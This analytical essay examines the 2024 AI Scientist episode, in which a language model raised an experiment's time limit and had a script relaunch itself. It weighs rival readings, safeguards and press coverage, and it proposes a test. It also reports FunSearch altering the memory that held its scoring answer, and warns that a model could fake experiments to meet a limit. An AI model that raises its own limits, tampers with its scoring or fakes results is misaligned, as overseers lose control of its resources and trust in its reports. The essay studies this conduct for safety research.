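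The released prompt may explain the relaunch. In it, the developers tell the model that "we will run the command" after each change and that the change must use the given command format, meaning that the edited script must work when the harness runs it. In nostalgebraist's view, the model took this to mean that it should add the command to the script if nothing else was running it. The model's comment about automatically starting the next experiment fits this explanation, but does not show how the model interpreted the prompt.

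### The recommended safeguards

Lu and colleagues recommend running the system in a container, restricting its internet access to Semantic Scholar, and limiting its storage. They repeat the advice about containers and web access in the instructions that accompany the code.

A container gives a program its own files and its own list of processes, separate from the rest of the computer. It would have made the relaunched scripts easier to stop, because shutting down a container ends every process inside it. But containers do not usually limit processes or disk space unless the user sets those limits, so the separate advice on storage is important. With a storage limit, the checkpoints would have caused an error long before they reached a terabyte, and the harness could have returned that error to the model as another bug to fix.

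The harness needs internet access to search Semantic Scholar and, unless the user runs a model locally, to reach the language model's provider. The experiment itself normally needs neither connection once the data are in place. A user could therefore install approved libraries beforehand and cut off `experiment.py` from the internet completely, which would also prevent the system from downloading unfamiliar libraries.

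None of these measures stops a model from raising a time limit written in the script it is editing. To enforce the limit, the harness has to keep its own clock, as the released version does, and the experiment must not be able to change the harness. If both run in the same container with the same permissions, the experiment's code could still alter the harness's files and affect later runs. Users can prevent this by running the experiment in a separate container or making the harness's files read-only.

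## What the time-limit edit shows: the rival readings

When an experiment ran past its two-hour limit, a language model edited the script to allow four hours. People who agree on these facts have interpreted the edit in four ways: as a small case of an AI system seeking resources, as a shallow fix, as ordinary editing that broke no rule, and as a creative exploit that could be dangerous in a more capable system. These readings overlap, and most of their proponents were more cautious than the headlines suggest.

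### A small case of instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is a claim about means, and the reasoning behind it is short. Let V(T) be the best result that an agent can achieve with T hours of computing. Any plan that fits into two hours also fits into four, so as long as the extra time costs the agent nothing,

V(4) ≥ V(2),

whatever the agent's goal is. Similar reasoning applies to money, storage and freedom from interference. A capable agent should therefore tend to acquire such things, and to remove limits on them, even if nobody designed it to. The thesis worries people because it applies to agents with harmless goals too, and because some limits exist to keep a system safe.

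The time-limit edit fits this pattern. The system had to produce a paper, and when the limit stopped its experiment, it tried to double the limit. Nobody had asked it to obtain more computing time. Zvi quoted a post by someone called Simeon, who saw an agent removing obstacles to reach a "completely unrelated" goal, as people worried about AI had long predicted.

Zvi saw the same pattern in the system's other accidents: "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself." But he also called the episode a "harmless toy example" and said that was the best kind, because it pointed to future problems before anyone got hurt. He also quoted the campaign group Pause AI, which said that nobody would find such bloopers funny once AI could spread across computers by itself.

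Others he quoted were less certain. The researcher Anders Sandberg thought the accidents sounded like those of EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the late 1970s. On the time limit, he said much depended on how well the system had understood what it was trying to do. Another researcher, Davidad, recalled Nate Soares's argument that agents under time pressure would first learn to manage their memory, then learn about resources in general, and from there learn to seek power and deceive. Davidad found it reassuring that a system that goes straight to deception is easier to catch, but added that it was easy to catch only because it lacked skill.

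The model wrote in a comment that it proposed to increase the limit, so anyone reading the code could see what it had done and why. This makes "deception" a poor description of the edit.

The system's other accidents add little support. The script that relaunched itself trained a small neural network and did not contain the language model or the harness, so the extra processes were not copies of the AI Scientist and could not help it write a paper. The commenter nostalgebraist, replying to Zvi, made a similar point about the checkpoints. He thought the system had only wasted time and storage.

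The pattern may also partly reflect which bugs people notice. People soon notice a bug that fills a terabyte of storage or starts endless processes, but one that saves too few checkpoints or ends an experiment early may only make one paper slightly worse. Even if a system's mistakes were equally likely to use too much computing or too little, people would mostly remember the ones that used too much.

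### A shallow fix

A commenter on Zvi's piece compared the system to a junior engineer. The commenter had seen inexperienced engineers respond to a failing unit test, a small check that code works, by raising its timeout or changing what it checked, without giving a reason. These engineers thought the goal was to make the test pass, when it was to show that the code was correct. The commenter thought the model's notes read like the work of someone who barely understood the task and tried the first thing that came to mind.

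This is plausible because the harness reports a timeout to the model as an error to fix. In its comment, the model listed increasing the limit as the first remedy. A Slashdot reader called increasing the limit the most "braindead" way to fix a timeout and said that of course a language model had chosen it.

Elsewhere, the system showed little insight into its errors. In the Siegen test, Beel and colleagues watched it cycle through faulty versions of the same code. It also made simple repairs that the developers welcomed, such as adding the results folder they had forgotten to create. A habit of fixing whatever stops the script could explain both that repair and the unwelcome change to the time limit.

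The shallow-fix reading does not explain the relaunch as well, because the model's comment there mentions no failure.

One edit also does very little to separate a shallow fix from resource-seeking. Suppose that a resource-seeking system would raise the limit after 90 per cent of timeouts, and a system that makes shallow fixes would do so after 60 per cent (both figures are invented). Seeing the edit once would multiply the odds in favour of resource-seeking by

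0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

Someone who had put the chance of resource-seeking at 5 per cent should now put it at about 7 per cent.

### An edit that broke no rule

nostalgebraist went further than the commenter who blamed a lack of understanding. He argued that, as far as anyone could tell, the system had done nothing it was not supposed to do. He distinguished between a rule of a game and a move within it. In chess, taking the opponent's queen is a move, but taking two turns in a row breaks a rule. The limit appeared to be part of the script that the model had to edit, and nothing he could find marked it as different from any other line, so changing it looked like a move.

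He blamed the relaunch on the wording of the prompt. The developers did not explain that the "we" in "we will run the command" meant a separate program that the model could not see. They then added, in capital letters, that the proposed change must "use this command format". But "use" can also mean "run", and a model that read it that way would put the command into the script.

The ambiguity shows how the mistake could happen, but it does not make the model's reading a good one. A careful reader would take "we will run the command" to mean that someone else would run it. The developers also reported the relaunch in only one run. If that was the only case, the system normally handled the prompt correctly, and the wording explains a rare mistake rather than a general tendency.

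The argument about the time limit rests on the prompt not addressing the matter, which is not the same as giving permission. The developers clearly wanted a faster experiment, and they complained that the system had not tried to shorten it. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar gap in a nuclear fusion project. Researchers trained a controller to hold plasma steady in a reactor, and it succeeded partly by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists would never have used the coils that way, but nobody had built that knowledge into the controller. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again, and the team removed the controller's access to the coils.

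The controller had broken no rule it had been given, but its strategy was still unacceptable. The same could be true of the time-limit edit. nostalgebraist's argument is a good defence against the charge that the system disobeyed, but it does not show that the system did what the developers wanted.

His comment also started an argument about who checks alarming claims. One reader complained that people who are pessimistic about AI rarely fact-check arguments on their own side. Another, habryka, called this false, saying he had strongly upvoted nostalgebraist's comment and abandoned a similar one of his own because nostalgebraist had already made the right points. So people can take the risks of AI seriously and still think this example is weak.

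### The developers' reading

In 2024 the developers called the edits creative and said that bypassing an experimenter's constraints could have implications for AI safety. In an account they supplied to Dharna and colleagues two years later, they called the edits "sneaky" but said such attempts were easy to spot and patch at current levels of ability. They were more concerned about what a "more Machiavellian and devious agent" might try, and about how people could oversee it.

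This reading belongs to an older line of research. Dharna and colleagues present *AI Finds A Way* as a sequel to a collection about artificial evolution that the developers had cited when they called the edits creative. In a well-known 1994 case from this research, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move quickly, and some became tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Researchers can find such results creative without assuming that the towers understood the task, because the designers did not expect them.

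The developers' reading has the advantage of needing no claim about what the model knew or wanted. Dharna and colleagues argue that a system under pressure to succeed will use any loophole its designers leave, and will treat a guardrail as just another part of its environment. On this view, the time-limit edit is worrying, whatever its cause, because the developers had not foreseen it.

The comparison with Sims's creatures is limited because the two behaviors arose differently. Sims's program tested many creatures and kept those that scored well, so falling spread because it earned high scores. The AI Scientist's language models had already finished training, and nothing in the system rewarded them for longer time limits; one model proposed a single edit after a single failure. Its earlier training may have encouraged fixes of this kind, but the developers have given no evidence of that.

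Dharna and colleagues also go beyond the evidence in their closing discussion, where they cite the edit as an example of how a model can "explicitly lie or cheat to achieve its goals". The model openly described its change, so it did not lie, and it cheated only if it broke a rule. They describe the episode in a chapter on AI for science and conclude that a system may find it easier to exploit research equipment than to do honest research.

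The collection also can't show how common such behaviour is, because its authors asked contributors for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe. Researchers whose projects produced no surprises had no reason to contribute.

The developers are confident that people can easily spot these edits, which is reasonable for a raised time limit because anyone can find it by comparing two versions of a script. The system also made changes that were harder to catch, such as those that leaked future tokens in a few language-modelling projects. Those leaks better illustrate the oversight problem the developers describe, although they attracted far less attention.

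### How the story changed in the press

Most readers probably learned of the story from Ars Technica, whose opening paragraph now circulates in two versions. In the version Slashdot quoted on 14 August 2024, the day after the announcement, the system "began unexpectedly modifying its own code" to get more time. *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a notice from NISO, a standards body for libraries and publishers, quotes the wording as "attempting to modify its own experiment code". The notice mentions a discussion from the last week of August, so its quotation is probably the later one.

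The differences match the correction that Ars Technica made to its headline, so the site probably revised the opening too. Both changes were improvements, because "modifying" suggests that the system succeeded in getting more time, and "its own code" suggests that it altered the program that runs it.

Some readers did take the original wording that way. One person on Slashdot asked whether the developers had given the model access to code that "affects its own operation", and several joked about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Another reader dismissed the story as clickbait and wrote that the developers had never called the behaviour unexpected. That last claim was wrong, because Lu and colleagues had promised "interesting and unexpected things" near the top of their announcement. But the same reader pointed out that nobody seemed to have limited what the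 model could edit, which became nostalgebraist's main argument.

The misleading phrase in Ars Technica's original article came from the announcement, in which Lu and colleagues had written that the system tried to "modify its own code".

Popular retellings went further. Talk Android's *AI stuns researchers by rewriting its own code to overcome limitations* called the event unprecedented and said that the system was changing its "underlying code". The NewsTalkers' *This was bound to happen*, an article on a discussion site, said that it had tried to modify a startup script, and that this showed a degree of initiative which concerned the researchers. The accounts differ mainly in what they say the system changed:

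| Account | What the system changed or tried to change |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, in the announcement | "its own execution script" and "its own code" |
| Ars Technica, as Slashdot quoted it | "its own code" |
| Ars Technica, as NISO quoted it | "its own experiment code" |
| Talk Android | "its own underlying code" |
| The NewsTalkers | "the startup script that defined its runtime" |

The wording NISO quoted comes closest to describing `experiment.py`, the file the system apparently edited. A startup script would be part of the harness, and no published evidence shows that the system changed the harness.

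### Did the model know about the limit?

Saying that the model "knew" about the limit could mean it knew that a limit existed, that a person had chosen it, or that this person wanted it left alone. After the failure, the model had a message that the run had timed out after 7,200 seconds, so it knew that some limit existed. It might have guessed that a person had chosen such a round figure. No known prompt told it to leave the limit alone.

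Developers can easily supply this information. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes another system that runs experiments by writing code. The system's prompt includes the same limit of 7,200 seconds, a warning that a container will terminate any experiment that takes longer, and a request that the model reduce the size of the experiment if it keeps reaching the limit, preferably by using less data rather than changing the method. A model that raised the limit after receiving these instructions would be much harder to defend.

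On the available evidence, nostalgebraist is probably right that the AI Scientist's model had no such guidance, although the developers may have used a different prompt when they took the screenshots.

### Did the edit reach beyond the assigned file?

The system changed a file that the developers had given it to change. The evidence is strongest on this point, and it favours the less alarming readings.

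FunSearch, Google DeepMind's program for mathematical discovery, went further than changing a time limit. It uses a language model to write small functions, which a separate program scores. Alex Novikov, one of its researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found where the computer's memory held the correct answer used for scoring, then altered that memory to make the answer easier to match. The equivalent for the AI Scientist would be an experiment that changed the harness or the saved baseline results, and neither screenshot shows anything like that.

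### Did the model treat the limit as a constraint?

A system can get around a limit without representing it as something people want to keep. The model's comment treats the limit as a technical fault and does not mention the developers' wishes or any reason for the limit.

Some models of that period could comment on their testers' purposes. In March 2024 an Anthropic researcher described a memory test in which the team hid one sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents. Claude 3 Opus found the sentence and added that somebody might have put it there as a joke or to test its attention. Dharna and colleagues include this in their collection. A similar remark from the AI Scientist, for example that the developers would probably object to a longer limit, would have been strong evidence that it recognised a constraint, but nobody has published one.

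The absence of such a comment is weaker evidence, because programmers normally use comments to explain what code does, not whether they have permission to write it. Dharna and colleagues also say it is still an open question whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. Sandberg had asked how well the system scored on situational awareness, its understanding of what it is and what is happening around it. Another commenter on Zvi's piece said the models the system used were generally bad at this and saw that as a further reason for doubt. The developers have not said which model made the edit, so nobody can test that model's situational awareness.

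### Does the reason matter if the limit goes up anyway?

The commenter who made the junior-engineer comparison thought that, in some sense, the system's reasons did not matter, because the result was misaligned behaviour whether it fully understood the situation or only saw a barrier between itself and the green tick. In a passage that Slashdot quoted, Ars Technica made the related point that a system does not need to be self-aware to be dangerous if it can write and run code without supervision.

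This is right about immediate damage. A full disk causes the same problems whether the model acted from ambition or carelessness, and the sensible precautions are the same. The developers could see that they should put the time limit where the model could not change it, without knowing the model's motives.

The reason matters much more for predicting what a system will do next. If the model raised the limit because nobody had told it not to, a sentence in the prompt should prevent most repetitions. If it was seeking computing time as a resource, it would have a motive to find another way around the limit, and perhaps to describe its changes less openly. Greater capability might make the first kind of system safer, because it would understand the developers' wishes better, but would make the second kind more dangerous. Anyone who cites the 2024 edit as a warning about future systems therefore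 needs some evidence about which kind of system made it.

Explicit instructions help with this but do not settle it. In the 2025 tests by Luo and colleagues, AI Scientist-v2 often replaced both of the measures they had told it to use. That clearly broke its instructions, and nobody has shown that the time-limit edit did the same. Yet they found no sign that it replaced the measures to make its results look better. An agent can break an explicit instruction through carelessness, so researchers also need to check whether the breach helped it and whether it tried to hide what it did.

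### A test that would separate the readings

Researchers could rerun the 2024 system and vary what the model is told about the time limit. They would first have to put a time check back into `experiment.py`, because the released version keeps the limit in the harness. They would choose experiments that run too long as written but could finish in time with less data or fewer training steps. After each timeout, they would record whether the model shortened the experiment or raised the limit.

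Three versions of the prompt would be enough for a basic test. The last two columns give the results to expect from each kind of system:

| What the prompt says about the limit | If the model makes shallow fixes | If the model seeks resources |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the released prompt | It often raises the limit | It often raises the limit |
| The limit exists, and the model should shrink the experiment to fit | It rarely raises the limit | It raises the limit less often, but still does so |
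| Nobody may change the limit | It almost never raises the limit | It sometimes raises the limit or finds another way round |

The first version reproduces the original situation, where both explanations lead to the same behaviour, so most of the evidence for telling them apart would come from the other two. Researchers could also include some experiments that finish well within the limit. A model making shallow fixes would have no reason to change the limit there, while a resource-seeking one might raise it in advance.

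The test would not separate the shallow-fix reading from nostalgebraist's. Both can be true, since a model may raise a limit without much thought and without breaking a rule. The developers' warning is about future systems, so checking it would mean repeating the test with more capable models. The warning would have direct support if those models raised a forbidden limit more often or hid the change better.

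Researchers would do best to start with the original models. The developers used open versions of Llama and DeepSeek, which researchers can still run even if the companies behind the other models withdraw them. A result from a 2026 model would help judge present risks, but it would be weak evidence of why a 2024 model made this edit.

Somebody would have to read the code as well as count the raised limits, because a model under a strict limit might finish on time by faking the experiment. The *CodeScientist* prompt warns the model about a common error of this kind, writing code that "simulates" a procedure it is unsure how to carry out. A count alone would record the faked run as obedience, although faking the experiment would harm the research more than a longer run would.

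The test need not take much computing time. If models raised the limit after 60 per cent of timeouts with the silent prompt and 30 per cent with the stated limit, about 42 timeouts for each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The three versions would need 126 timeouts in total, which would take 252 hours at two hours each, or about four hours if researchers used smaller experiments and a two-minute limit. Showing that a model almost never breaks an explicit ban would take more runs. If none of the 42 runs with the ban produced a raised limit, the true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. Lowering that ceiling to 1 per cent would take about 300 runs with no raised limit.
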